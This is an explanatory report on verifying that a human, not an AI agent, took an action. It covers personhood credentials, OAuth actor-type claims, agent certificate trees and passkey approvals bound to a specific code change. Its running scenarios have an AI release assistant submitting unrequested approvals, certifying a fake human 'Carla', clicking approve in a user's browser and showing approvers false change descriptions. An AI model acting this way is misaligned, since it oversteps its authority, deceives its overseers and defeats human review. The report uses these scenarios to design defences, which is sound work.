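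The speaker chose the iris because it carries a lot of information. This matters because enrolment is much harder than unlocking a phone. A phone compares one face with one stored template, while enrolment compares each newcomer with everyone already in the system. If two strangers match by mistake with probability *p*, and *n* people have enrolled, the system wrongly refuses a new applicant with a probability of roughly *n* × *p*. World claims more than 18 million verified people, according to UC Today's *What If You Weren’t Actually There?*. If all of them were in one iris database, keeping wrongful refusals below one in 1,000 would require *p* to be below about one in 18 billion.

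Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes three levels of World ID verification (a selfie, a government ID and an iris scan at an Orb), and each service chooses which to require. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI tools could already fake a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence. A service that accepts the selfie level gets a valid proof but much weaker evidence that the holder is human than the Orb provides, so I would be reluctant to treat the levels as interchangeable for a human-only decision.

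An issuer can accept identity documents and rely on the state to have checked that the holder is a person. Many passports hold a chip with data that the government has signed, so an issuer can check one without relying on a photograph. Newer tools let the holder prove a fact from a document without showing the document. *World open-sources ProveKit, a zero-knowledge identity proving toolkit* (The Block, 2026) reports on one that proves age, nationality or possession of a valid ID from a phone or browser. *OpenAC* (Eagen, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) compares its design for anonymous credentials with the requirements of the EU's digital identity wallet.

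It is harder for an issuer to check that a person has not already enrolled than to check that their passport is genuine. A person with two nationalities can hold two genuine passports, and a renewed passport usually has a new number, so an issuer that checks only passport numbers may enrol the same person again. A permanent national number solves this but creates a privacy problem. If the issuer stores hashes of nine-digit numbers, anyone who obtains the list can hash all one billion possibilities and recover every number.

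A keyed function can give each identity a tag that nobody can predict without the key. In EthSystems' *Resilient Plural Identity*, the holder proves ownership of an existing identity and then obtains a tag from a network of servers, which holds the key but doesn't see the identity. The same identity always produces the same tag. *Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold version, in which several servers must cooperate. If a list of tags leaks, these designs protect the identities behind it, but a person with several identities can still get several tags.

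Vouching requires neither scanners nor identity papers. The system starts with a few trusted members, who vouch for people they know, who then vouch for others. Adler and colleagues consider this strong evidence that a person exists but weak evidence that they enrolled only once, since someone with two separate social circles may get a credential from each. Some communities start with in-person gatherings, because nobody can attend two at the same time. Vouching for people met only online is riskier, since an agent could build up several friendly personas over months and get each one vouched for.

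For an open vote or forum, iris scans probably protect best against duplicates, and documents are the easiest method to introduce where nearly everyone has them. Vouching suits a community like the kernel developers, who already meet and work together.

### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

Biometric enrolment draws the sharpest privacy objections, because a person can replace a stolen password but not an iris. World replies that it never has access to the images. According to the company's account in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb scanner sends its data to the user's phone and deletes it, and three outside organisations compare encrypted iris codes without seeing them. Cryptographers can examine the protocol, but confirming that every scanner behaves as described is harder. Adler and colleagues note that publishing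 the Orb's hardware plans helps but does not fully settle this. By 2024 several countries had investigated or restricted the project, and some had since lifted their restrictions.

Even if the system is sound, it may discourage people from speaking freely. Dana might fear that the forum can trace her reviews to her passport, and she probably can't check the mathematics herself. A dishonest service could also exploit her confusion by asking her to upload her ID to "renew" the credential. Adler and colleagues mainly reply that without personhood credentials, services overrun by AI accounts may demand full legal identification, which may be worse. This is a good argument for replacing ID checks with credentials, but a weaker one for adding credentials to a forum that currently requires no identification.

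Exclusion is a serious problem with the document route. The World Bank counts 800 million people without a legal identity and 2.9 billion without access to a digital one. World's speaker presents the iris scan as an answer because it requires no papers, but people still need to be able to reach an Orb. Adler and colleagues suggest making the credential optional for basic services and giving people several ways to enrol. Offering several ways to enrol would also work for human-only decisions, but the credential can't be optional there.

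A single issuer would have the power to decide who counts as a person online. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a company could favour its own business. Some critics are uneasy about World's links to a cryptocurrency and to the head of OpenAI. Adler and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, state in their 2024 proposal that they endorse no particular system. They recommend multiple competing issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential.

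Accepting several issuers weakens uniqueness. If the forum accepts three, Dana can enrol with each and open three accounts, each with a different nullifier. This may be acceptable for a forum, because three fake supporters do far less harm than 3,000. EthSystems defends the same compromise, allowing people to hold several identities as long as mass fakes remain too expensive. In a close ballot, three votes for one person would be unacceptable. Issuers that rely on the same national ID could check for duplicates together, but participation would then depend on that ID again.

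### A person enrolled, but who is acting?

Suppose Dana is a real person, the issuer enrolled her once, and her phone holds the only copy of her secret. The forum receives a valid proof with an unused nullifier. Like a signature under Ben's key, the proof shows only that something with access to the secret produced it, and that could be an AI agent on Dana's unlocked phone.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone might hand a verified account to an AI agent, and that "authentication farms" could emerge, where people pass the check and then give the accounts to bots. Their defence is mainly to limit the scale of this by giving each person few credentials. This works well against thousands of fake accounts, but it doesn't help a maintainer who needs to know whether a person wrote a particular review. Deliberate lending, including through World's AgentKit for human-backed agents, raises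 further questions about delegation. A dishonest or hacked issuer could also create credentials that don't belong to any person.

Privacy makes misuse harder to notice. A bank may block a card that someone uses in two countries within an hour, but the issuer of a personhood credential can't see where Dana uses hers. Each service sees only her activity on its own site, so an agent could use her credential on fifty sites without anyone noticing.

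Repeated checks can show that the enrolled person still controls the credential at the time of each check. World's white paper, as reproduced in WorldDAO's *World ID implementing PoP at scale*, describes comparing a new selfie with a face template on the user's phone, or sending the user back to an Orb for another iris scan. World's sessions show only that a service is still dealing with the same World ID, which someone else could now be using.

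*BioBind* goes further by including both the expiry time of a biometric capture and the service's current challenge in the proof, so an old proof or an old capture won't pass. An agent would need Dana to be scanned again each time a capture expired. But a capture that stays valid for five minutes shows only that she was at the device at some point in those five minutes. She could look into the camera to open the forum, walk away, and leave the agent to post the review.

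## How do signed tokens and certificates mark an actor as an AI agent?

Issuers were signing statements about an actor's type well before AI agents became a concern. Under the EU's 2014 eIDAS Regulation on electronic identification and signatures, only a natural person (a human being) can create an electronic signature. A legal person, such as a company or public agency, creates an electronic seal instead. Signatures and seals use a private key in the same way but have different legal effects. A qualified signature, the highest grade, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, while a qualified seal creates a presumption that the document came from the organisation and that nobody has altered it.

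ETSI EN 319 412-5, a European technical standard, defines a machine-readable statement that lets a verifier check whether a qualified certificate is for signatures, seals or website authentication. If Ben approves change 812 with a qualified signature, the release system can check from his certificate that a supervised issuer tied the key to a human.

The standard defines no value for software. An AI agent is neither a natural nor a legal person under this law, so it can only sign with someone else's certificate. A company could let an agent apply its seal, and a verifier couldn't tell that seal from one an employee applied. Qualified signatures are stricter and require that the signatory can, with a high level of confidence, keep the signing key under their sole control. An agent that can use Ben's key breaks this condition, but his certificate stays the same.

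### The parties in an OAuth token

OAuth comes closer, because its tokens can name both the person whose authority is in use and the software that is using it. When Ben gives a program access to a service, the issuer, which OAuth calls an authorization server, signs an access token for it. Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which are signed lists of named claims. Three of these claims identify parties:

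- `sub`, the subject, is the party whose authority the token carries.
- `client_id` is the registered program that obtained the token, which OAuth calls the client.
- `act`, the actor, is the party using the subject's authority.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, 2020) introduced the `act` claim, and two newer drafts add the actor's type. In Mora and colleagues' draft, `sub_profile` gives the type of the subject, or of an actor when it appears inside `act`, and `client_profile` gives the type of the client. McGuinness's draft sets rules for the `act` claim itself. Each actor entry must contain an identifier and the organisation whose naming system the identifier belongs to, since two companies may each have an "agent-7". The entry should also contain a type.

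Auth0, a company that runs login systems for other businesses, already issues tokens of this kind. Its *Agent Identity in Tokens* lists five types: `user`, `ai_agent`, `service`, `browser_app` and `native_app`. The feature is in early access, and an administrator has to switch on the type claims for each service that receives them. A token's contents depend on how the program obtained it.

| How the program gets the token | Subject's type | Client's type | Actor |
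|---|---|---|---|
| An agent logs in as itself | `ai_agent` | `service ai_agent` | None |
| A person logs in through a program linked to an agent | `user` | `ai_agent` | The agent |
| An agent exchanges a token that a person already has | `user` | `service ai_agent` | The agent, with the person's original app nested inside |

In two of the three cases, the subject's type is `user` even though an agent's program receives the token. A service that reads only this field will mistake the agent for a person.

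### Checking one token

Suppose the software company runs an AI release assistant, and Ben logs in through it to ask about change 812. The assistant then submits an approval that he never asked for. In Auth0's format, its token might decode as follows, with invented names and shortened values:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://release.company.example",
  "sub": "ben",
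  "sub_profile": "user",
  "client_id": "release-assistant",
  "client_profile": "ai_agent",
  "scope": "approve:changes",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791370800,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "NzbL..." },
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-7",
    "iss": "https://login.company.example",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
  }
}
```

The first two lines give the issuer and the intended recipient. The `scope` claim limits what the token can be used for, and `iat` and `exp` give the times of issue and expiry, in seconds since 1970. The `cnf` claim holds the fingerprint of a key. McGuinness requires the `iss` line inside `act`, but Auth0's own sample tokens leave it out.

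An earlier version of McGuinness's draft, from March 2026, lists the minimum checks for a service that receives a token with an actor in it. For the release system, they run in this order:

1. Token: the issuer's signature is valid, the release system trusts that issuer, the token names the release system as its recipient, and it has not expired. It passes.
2. Key: whoever presents the token must prove that they hold the key in `cnf`. In a delegated token this key belongs to the current actor, so the assistant passes with its own key. Ben's key plays no part.
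3. Subject: Ben may approve changes, so this check passes too.
4. Policy: the release system works out whether the decision depends on who is acting. Under the SLSA rule it does, because an approval has to come from a human.
5. Actor: the type inside `act` is `ai_agent`, so the release system refuses the approval.

A release system that stopped after the third check would count the assistant's approval as Ben's. The current draft permits this. McGuinness recommends checking subject and actor together for security-sensitive requests, but does not require every service to do so on every request.

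Mora and colleagues warn that a service must not treat the subject's type as a full description of the active party. Yet the sample policy code in their draft tests whether the client is a `service` and whether the subject is an `ai_agent` or a `user`, but never reads `act`. With Ben's token, it would apply only the rules for users. The draft presents the code as an illustration, but a developer could easily copy it.

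Types with several values are another weak point. Mora and colleagues advise against contradictory combinations but allow `user ai_agent` for an AI agent that works as a "digital employee". Under the March version of McGuinness's draft, a service with a list of accepted types would admit a party if any of the party's type values was on the list. A list containing only `user` would therefore let the digital employee in, unless a separate rule excluded agents. The April version leaves this to Mora and colleagues, who recommend the most restrictive outcome when rules conflict. For a human-only decision, a release system should accept a subject only if its type is exactly `user`.

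### Reading a chain of actors

If an agent passes its task to another program, the issuer can nest one `act` claim inside another. In RFC 8693 and McGuinness's draft, the outermost entry is the party making the current request, and the innermost is the first party the subject authorised. One example in Mora and colleagues' draft reverses this order. A user delegates to an agent, which delegates to a background service, but the agent's entry is outermost.

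A system that reads the chain of actors in the wrong order could mistake an agent for a person. When an agent exchanges a token that Ben obtained in his browser, Auth0 lists the agent as the outer actor and the browser app as the inner one. A release system that reads the chain in reverse would identify the browser app as the requester, and might well attribute the request to Ben himself. Refusing any chain that contains `ai_agent` at any level avoids the problem.

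This rule depends on the inner entries being accurate. The issuer's signature covers the whole list, but the earlier actors did not sign their own entries, so the verifier must rely on the latest issuer for their accuracy. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as informational only, and proposes six ways of recording a chain so that later services can validate it. According to the March version of McGuinness's draft, an issuer that copies an inner chain into a new token without checking it puts a trustworthy signature on unverified claims about earlier actors.

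### Where the drafts stand

Only RFC 8693 is approved by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth's specifications. The others are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless renewed. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, proposes a way to tell apart agents that run under one client identifier.

| Document | What it adds | Status in early October 2026 |
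|---|---|---|
| Jones | The `act` claim | Standards-track specification since January 2020 |
| Mora and colleagues | Type values and the fields for them | Individual draft, second version, due to expire on 17 October 2026 |
| McGuinness, actor profile | Rules for typed actors | Individual draft, first version, due to expire on 1 November 2026 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Actor chains that services can validate | Draft, second version, due to expire on 17 December 2026 |
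| McGuinness, instance profile | Identity of single running agents | Draft, first version, due to expire on 5 January 2027 |

The type field is at an early stage. After a meeting in Montreal, Sreyanth, who co-wrote the type proposal, was still asking the IETF's OAuth mailing list whether the group saw value in standardising it. Auth0's product therefore follows a draft that has changed once already and may change again. In March McGuinness limited chains to five levels, but the April version lets each service set its own limit.

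A company that controls both its issuer and its release system can use these fields now because it can decide what they mean. Until a standard exists, two organisations that want to rely on each other's labels would need a private agreement.

### What the issuer knew when it registered the client

Ben's token identified the assistant because somebody had told the issuer about the assistant. In Auth0's system, a token includes an agent's identity once a customer has linked the agent to a client. Without that link, the issuer has nothing to put in the `act` claim.

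If the agent skips the assistant and clicks through the company's ordinary release page in Ben's browser, the client is the release page's own web app. The token lists the subject as `user` and the client as `browser_app`, and it has no `act` claim. Every entry is true, but the fifth check has no actor to examine, so the release system treats the approval as Ben's own.

The label can also wrongly attribute a human's action to an agent. Ben might read the whole change in the assistant's window and press "approve" himself. His token would still name the agent as the actor, because he logged in through a client linked to it, and the release system would refuse his approval. Ben can easily fix this by approving again on the ordinary release page.

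The draft by Mora and colleagues lets a program declare its own type when it registers. The issuer must verify the declaration, but the draft does not specify how. It suggests options such as an administrator's approval, a check against known registries or a statement from an accountable third party. The authors concede that it can be hard to verify objectively that something is an AI agent. They still expect programs to declare their type accurately, because services base access on it and may reject or penalise a program that misrepresents itself.

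That expectation is reasonable where being an agent brings some advantage, and Mora and colleagues name `ai_agent` as an example of a privileged type that needs extra verification. In a human-only decision, the advantage comes from being classed as human, so issuers that serve such decisions should focus mainly on checking who gets the type `user`.

An issuer may also drop an honest declaration during registration. In one of the draft's examples, a program registers as `service ai_agent` and the issuer, following its own policy, records only `service`. Later tokens for the program then don't identify it as an agent. Mora and colleagues allow this because the issuer's record is meant to be authoritative, but a release system that checks only for `ai_agent` would miss the program.

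Software also changes after registration. A code editor that registered as a `native_app` in 2024 may since have gained a mode in which an AI model works unattended. Mora and colleagues recommend that issuers review the type whenever they renew or exchange a token, but an issuer will learn of the new mode only if someone reports it.

Several agents can also share one registration, and McGuinness points out that the client identifier then doesn't show which agent is running. The McGuinness instance draft would have an "agent attester" supply a statement about the particular agent, including its platform, model and runtime environment. This gives the issuer better information if the attester can observe the agent more closely than the issuer can.

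The type `user` depends on the issuer in the same way. Mora and colleagues define it as a human resource owner, a person who can grant access to something. But an issuer may assign the type from account records or a fixed mapping, and they caution that it doesn't indicate how strongly anyone authenticated. At the software company, `user` may mean that the personnel department met Ben, but a website with open sign-up would also assign it to the agent's invented "Carla".

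### A tree in which agents cannot vouch for people

An issuer can make a mistake about one client, but it would be worse if agents could issue human credentials themselves. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) rules this out by restricting who may certify whom.

In this design, certificates form a tree. At the root is a certificate authority, an organisation that others trust to issue certificates, and each link runs from an issuer to the party it certifies. Zhou writes the tree as *T* = (*V*, *E*, *r*, *τ*), where *V* is the set of parties, *E* the set of links, *r* the root, and *τ* a function that assigns each party a type. There are two types, agent (AG) and non-agent (NA). Non-agents include people, organisations and certificate authorities. The type rule is:

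if *τ*(*u*) = AG, then *τ*(*v*) = AG for every link (*u*, *v*) in *E*

An agent may therefore certify other agents but never a person or a company. For example, the root might certify the software company, which certifies Ben, who certifies his assistant, which certifies a helper that runs tests.

No chain of certificates can lead from an agent to a human. Induction proves this for any chain *v*₀ → *v*₁ → … → *v*ₙ that starts at an agent.

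- Base case: *v*₀ is an agent, because the chain starts at one.
- Inductive step: suppose *v*ₖ is an agent. The link from *v*ₖ to *v*ₖ₊₁ is in *E*, so by the type rule *v*ₖ₊₁ is an agent.

By induction, every party in the chain is an agent, including *v*ₙ. Humans are non-agents, so *v*ₙ is not a human.

On any path down from the root, the type can change only once, from non-agent to agent, so every certificate above Ben's must belong to a non-agent. A verifier that trusts the tree therefore doesn't need to check whether an agent higher up made up Ben's identity.

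Zhou's scheme depends heavily on the assumption that an attacker can take over agents but not non-agents, because the type rule places no limit on whom a non-agent may certify. If the company's personnel department accepts forged papers from "Carla", it will add her to the tree as a human without breaking the rule. An agent that can use Ben's key could certify her in the same way. The proof would still be correct, because it concerns the types recorded in the tree, where Carla is falsely listed as a non-agent.

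The assumption excludes the most important attacks on a human-only decision, because the obvious way for an agent to pass as human is to deceive a human issuer or borrow a human's key. Zhou acknowledges this limitation and refers to the usual protections for certificate systems, such as public logs of issued certificates, hardware protection for keys, short certificate lifetimes and approval of each certificate by several parties.

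### What the certificate records about an agent

Zhou's main concern is a different kind of false label. An agent may get a certificate when it can only write and test code, and later add a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Ordinary certificates remain valid after such a change. A "capability-bound certificate" therefore includes a hash of the agent's full list of tools, with their versions, code and permissions. Before each access, the verifier computes the hash of the tools in use and compares:

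*H*(current tools) = *H*(certified tools)

If one tool differs, the hashes differ and the verifier refuses access until someone issues a new certificate. This improves on a label that an issuer assigns once and never rechecks, but it is still limited by what the issuer could inspect. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only the public description (name, version and interface), so the supplier could replace the code behind it without changing the hash.

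The certificate also names the AI model that the agent runs. Zhou notes that a compromised agent could run another model and sign the output with its own key, and every signature check would pass. The proposed remedy is to run the declared model again on the same input and compare the results. If an agent passes *n* such comparisons on randomly chosen prompts, then with confidence 1 − *α* the share of prompts on which it would fail is at most:

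*ε* = 1 − *α*^(1/*n*)

With 50 prompts and 99% confidence, this is about 9%. The method works best with models that give nearly the same answer each time, and models vary widely in how consistent they are. In Zhou's tests, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 matched in 98.7% of character positions on average, while two runs of Kimi K2.5 matched in only 16.9%.

Replays can therefore support a claim that an agent runs a particular model, but not that an actor is human, because nobody can rerun a person's response, such as Ben's to change 812, and compare the outputs.

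### Does the verifier enforce the type rule?

The induction proof applies to a real system only if verifiers reject certificates that break the type rule. Zhou's paper states the rule as part of the model, but neither the certificate format nor the verification algorithm enforces it.

The certificate contains identifiers for the holder and its issuer, the holder's public key, the model, the tools, a set of limits, a commitment about reproducibility, start and end dates, and a signature. It has no field for actor type. A verifier might guess that a holder with a named model is an agent, but the paper does not define a certificate for humans or require the verifier to infer the type this way.

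The verification algorithm has four phases:

1. Chain: the chain starts at a trusted root, every signature is valid, and each holder's limits stay within those of its issuer.
2. Tools: the current tools match the certified ones.
3. Sensitivity: the requested credential is no more sensitive than the holder's limit allows.
4. Revocation: the issuer has not withdrawn the certificate.

Suppose Ben's assistant creates a new key pair and certifies it under the name "Carla", with narrower limits than its own and a tool list that Carla can match. The certificate has a valid signature from the assistant's key, its limits and tools pass the checks, and nobody has revoked it, so the algorithm grants access to anything within Carla's limits. If the release system then treats "Carla" as a person's name, the assistant controls a second reviewer, which the type rule forbids.

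The third phase offers some protection. Zhou sorts credentials into four tiers of sensitivity and reserves the highest, T0, for humans. A certificate's limit can't rise on the way down the tree. If Ben gives his assistant a limit of T1, neither the assistant nor anyone below it can give Carla T0. The company could therefore make release approval a T0 credential, and Carla couldn't approve releases. But the algorithm doesn't stop Ben from giving his assistant T0, so the protection depends on every human issuer knowing not to.

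Zhou's experiments don't test the type rule either, because no agent in them tried to certify a human. In the main experiment, a coordinating agent and four specialist agents carried out research tasks with real calls to Claude models. The system detected all seven attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. One attack involved an agent without a valid certificate chain, and another exceeded the permitted depth of delegation. Separate automated tests covered nine structural attacks, including one in which an agent issued a certificate with a higher tier than its own.

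The gap would be easy to close. Issuers could add a signed type field to each certificate, and the first phase could include one more test for each link:

if type(issuer) = AG and type(holder) ≠ AG, then refuse

The induction would then hold for every chain the algorithm accepts, as long as the algorithm treats a missing type as AG. The new test would add negligible time, since it only compares two short values, while Zhou's software took about 164 microseconds to check the signatures on a chain of five certificates.

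The release system would still need a finer distinction than agent and non-agent, because the company is also a non-agent and its certificate should not count as a second reviewer. Qualified certificates in the EU already separate natural persons from legal persons. A type field with the values "human", "organisation" and "agent" would combine that distinction with Zhou's rule.

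## How can an approval show that a person gave it?

The release system has recorded Ana's approval of change 812, but the only evidence is a click in a browser where she was logged in. As with Ben's borrowed session, an agent could have made that click, and every claim on file about Ana would still be true.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) distinguishes between evidence of who a party is, evidence that a policy allows a particular request, and evidence of what the system then did. The paper is about requests from agents, but an approval by Ana likewise needs its own evidence, separate from evidence of who she is.

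### What a passkey signs

A passkey is a key pair that Ana registers with one website. WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, calls whatever holds the private key an authenticator. It can be a phone, a USB security key or a program on a laptop. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the current version of the standard, describes a login that works like this:

1. The release system sends Ana's browser a random challenge.
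2. The browser puts the challenge and the website's address into a record called the client data, and passes a hash of it to the authenticator.
3. The authenticator asks Ana for a gesture, such as a touch or a fingerprint.
4. It writes its own record, the authenticator data, which contains a hash of the site's domain (32 bytes), a set of flags (1 byte) and a counter (4 bytes).
5. It signs the two parts joined together, and the release system checks the signature with Ana's public key.

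*σ* = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ *H*(client data))

An old signature fails because it contains an old challenge. A signature that Ana makes on a fake copy of the release page fails too, because the browser recorded the wrong address.

Two of the flags concern the person. The user-presence flag (value 1) means that someone made a simple gesture, usually a touch. The user-verification flag (value 4) means that the authenticator also checked a PIN, password or biometric. A flags byte of 5 means that both are set, and a flags byte of 1 means that only the user-presence flag is set.

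Every WebAuthn login must have the presence flag, but the verification flag counts only if the website requires verification. The default setting is "preferred", and a site that keeps it should ignore the verification flag. A release system that needs more than a touch therefore has to change the setting to "required".

Even the verification flag doesn't identify a person. W3C explains that it indicates the same user as at earlier verified logins, but that this "user" may be several people who share a device by knowing its PIN or enrolling their fingerprints. If Ana's colleague uses her PIN on her device, his approval will look like hers.

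### Who sets the flags

The authenticator sets both flags. The release system can check that nobody changed them afterwards, but it can't observe the touch or the fingerprint, so its operators have to decide how far to trust the authenticator.

The standard itself includes signed presence flags that were set without any person acting. W3C publishes sample logins with their private keys so that developers can test their software. In the first sample, the flags byte is 25, or 00011001 in binary. The last bit is the presence flag, and it is set even though a program calculated the whole example.

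The standard also defines virtual authenticators, programs that replace real devices in automated website tests. In these programs, user consent and successful user verification are both settings. Consent is on by default, and successful verification is off.

A program like this can't sign with the passkey on Ana's phone, because it doesn't have the private key. But if the release system lets anyone who is logged in as Ana add a passkey, an agent in her browser could register one that it controls, and every signature it made with that passkey would be valid for her account. The company can prevent this by handing out the security keys itself, or by requiring Ana's existing passkey before it accepts a new one.

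### What hardware attestation adds

A release system can request evidence about the authenticator when Ana registers it. In hardware attestation, the device signs a statement about the new public key with a separate attestation key, and a certificate links the attestation key to the manufacturer. The release system can then look up the model's properties, such as whether it keeps private keys in a secure chip and checks fingerprints itself. This gives the company a reason to believe the flags. Without hardware attestation, the authenticator provides either a self-signed statement or none, and W3C warns that in both cases it "provides no guarantees about its operation".

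Attestation describes the device that created the key, which may not be the device that uses it later. Many passkeys sync between a person's devices. Two further flags in the authenticator data show whether a passkey can be backed up and whether it has been. For approvals, the company could accept only passkeys that cannot leave the original device. Ana would then need a second registered device in case she loses the first.

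Attestation can show that a device is genuine, but W3C notes that attestation alone can't show that the device is the one the user intended, since an attacker who interferes with registration could substitute another of the same model. Attestation also can't show whose finger was on the sensor.

The risk to privacy depends on how many devices share an attestation key. If each device had its own, websites could compare the keys they receive and link a person's accounts. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by giving the same key to a batch of devices, and some systems obtain a new certificate for every passkey. Tracking matters a great deal to Dana, who uses a pseudonym on a forum, but hardly matters to Ana's employer, which already knows who she is.

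Requiring attestation also excludes some devices. A website can request a particular kind of attestation, but the authenticator determines which kind it provides, and the website can only accept or refuse the result. The software company can buy suitable security keys for Ana and Ben, but an association that required attestation from 10,000 voting members would turn away everyone whose phone or password manager doesn't provide it.

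### Binding the approval to change 812

Suppose Ana logs in with an attested security key and a fingerprint. The signature shows that someone unlocked her key at that moment, but it isn't tied to change 812. An agent could wait until she has logged in and then approve any change.

European payment rules address the same problem. The code that authorises a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and the code becomes invalid if either changes (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026). Their paper, *Approve What, Exactly?*, applies this idea to AI agents in a system called Agent Step-Up (ASU), which puts a commitment to the exact action into the passkey challenge.

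For Ana's approval, the release system could first write down what it is asking her to approve. The values here are invented and shortened:

```json
{
  "action": "approve-change",
  "repository": "payments-service",
  "branch": "release",
  "change": 812,
  "commit": "9c4e...",
  "approver": "ana",
  "nonce": "7f2a...",
  "expires": 1791367500
}
```

The `commit` value is a hash that identifies the exact version of the code, so it changes if anyone edits a line. The `nonce` is a long random number that makes each request different, even if Ana has to approve the same version twice. This request expires after five minutes.

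The release system then computes a digest of the record and uses it as the challenge:

*d* = *H*(encoded record)

The encoding has to be canonical, meaning that each record can be written in only one way. Otherwise, as Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out, two records with the same meaning could have different digests, and it might be unclear what somebody authorised. Ana's device signs in the usual way, but the client data now contains *d*, so her signature also covers the record.

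When the signature arrives, the release system makes these checks:

1. Request: it finds the record that it stored, which has not expired and has no earlier approval.
2. Client data: the challenge equals *d*, and the address is the company's own release page.
3. Flags: presence and verification are both set.
4. Signature: it is valid under the public key of the attested device registered to Ana.
5. Authority: Ana may approve changes to this branch, and she hasn't already counted as a reviewer of this one.
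6. Release: the system marks the record as used, and will release only code that matches `commit`.

The fifth check is separate because even a perfect signature doesn't give Ana authority she lacks. *Provable Authority* (2026), a design for approving transactions inside organisations, also requires an approver to have independent authority for the transaction.

The sixth check concerns what happens after the approval, which existing agent software often handles badly. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents. In four of the eight where they could measure how firmly an approval was tied to an action, the action could still change after a person had approved it. None of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

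| What the agent does | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Clicks "approve" in Ana's browser | There is no passkey signature |
| Submits Ana's approval of change 811 | The challenge is wrong (check 2) |
| Submits the same approval twice | The record is already used (check 1) |
| Edits the code after Ana approves it | The code no longer matches (check 6) |
| Gives Ana a false description of the change | None of the six checks |

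Dana's forum needs a different version, because it shouldn't learn who she is. In *A-Tag* (2026), a device checks that a live person is present, and its secure chip then signs the digest of a file. Users can register a key without giving their identity. A forum could use this to show that a person was present when the device signed a review, but it would still need a personhood credential to tell whether ten reviews came from ten people.

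### What Ana sees before she signs

The last row of the table is a problem because most authenticators don't display what they sign. Ana's phone may ask for her fingerprint and name the website, but *d* is a meaningless string of characters, so she relies on some other screen to see what it stands for. If the agent controls that screen, it can show her a harmless change while her device signs the digest of a dangerous one, and all six checks would pass.

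Some agents ask for approval in their own chat window and accept a "yes" there. Anyone who can write in the chat can supply that answer, and the model may also misread who wrote it. Moving the question to Ana's phone helps only if the agent doesn't write the text she sees. According to *I-HITL* (2026), World's package for human approval of agent actions uses the World app to show a description that the agent wrote, and nothing ties that description to the resulting proof.

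In ASU, a gateway on a separate machine receives the agent's request and writes the approval card from the request itself. The agent may add an explanation, but the card marks it as untrusted. Ana's phone signs the digest, and the gateway then carries out the stored request, so the agent cannot replace it.

Kodathala and colleagues tested ASU in 27,108 scripted trials and 609 further attack cases. ASU stopped every attempt to swap the action or reuse an approval, while approvals that weren't tied to an action allowed all of them. When agents gave false descriptions, a simulated approver who compared the request with the original task let through 54% of attacks if the agent had written the card's text, and 3% if the gateway had.

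The researchers also used 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 98% of attacks with the gateway's card and 30% without it, though with the card they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The results are good evidence that a trustworthy description gives an approver the information to spot an attack. But no humans took part in any of the experiments, so the results don't show how often Ana would spot one.

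In these experiments, using the phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation box on the computer where the agent runs. That finding depends on the box remaining trustworthy. If the agent could take over Ana's laptop, she would still need a separate device.

Code is also harder to display than a payment. An amount and a payee fit on a phone screen, but change 812 may run to thousands of lines, and Ana can't tell what they do from a card with the commit hash. If she reads the code on a laptop that the agent controls, the agent could hide the important lines. A careful company would let her review it on a machine where no agent runs, and show the commit hash there too so that she can compare it with the one on her phone.

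### Keys for agents and approvals by people

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) proposes something like a passkey for agents. Ordinary passkeys don't suit agents because each use requires a human gesture. In this design, a background program called the Agent Authenticator holds keys in secure hardware and signs for the agent, so the AI model never has access to the keys.

Only one of the design's four keys belongs to a person. This is the approver key, an ordinary passkey on the person's own device. The other three identify the Agent Authenticator, sign the agent's requests and sign a log of what it did.

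Suppose Ana's assistant wants to publish the finished software. The Agent Authenticator first checks the request against Ana's mandate, a standing permission that she signed earlier. It then fills in a structure called AgentData, which includes the publishing service's address and challenge, the action, a counter and a hash of the mandate. Two new flags take the place of presence and verification:

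- `mb` means that the agent is acting within its mandate.
- `ha` means that a human approved this specific action.

If the mandate requires fresh approval for publishing, the Agent Authenticator sends a summary to Ana's phone. Her passkey signs the hash of the AgentData, and the agent includes both her signature and its own in the request. The service checks the agent's key, the address, the challenge, the counter and the mandate before it checks Ana's approval.

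Like the presence flag, `ha` is only a report from the program that sets it. Ana's attached signature is much better evidence, because the Agent Authenticator can't produce it without her passkey. The design also grades the protection of the agent's key from level 0 (software only) to level 3 (hardware that also isolates the agent's code). A high grade means the key is hard to steal, but it doesn't show whether a human was involved.

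Ana's signature here permits an agent to act, which is different from reviewing a change as one of two required people. The release system should ask Ana directly for her review of change 812. Sending her review through an agent has no benefit and would make the record harder to interpret.

Ganesan has not built the full system and reports no measurements or user study, but instead judges how the design would have performed in five real incidents. One was the Shai-Hulud worm, which stole publishing tokens and inserted itself into the software packages its victims maintained. Ganesan concludes that the design would have blocked the worm, because each publication would have needed a person's approval and the stolen credentials would not have worked on other machines. This is plausible if the maintainers would have read the approval requests and refused them.

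Most desktop computers can't prove which program asked the hardware for a signature, so the Agent Authenticator has to check this in software. An attacker with administrator rights can defeat that check. Ganesan excludes such attackers from the analysis, but they matter for human approvals too, because the Agent Authenticator also writes the summary that Ana reads on her phone.

### A law that requires two people

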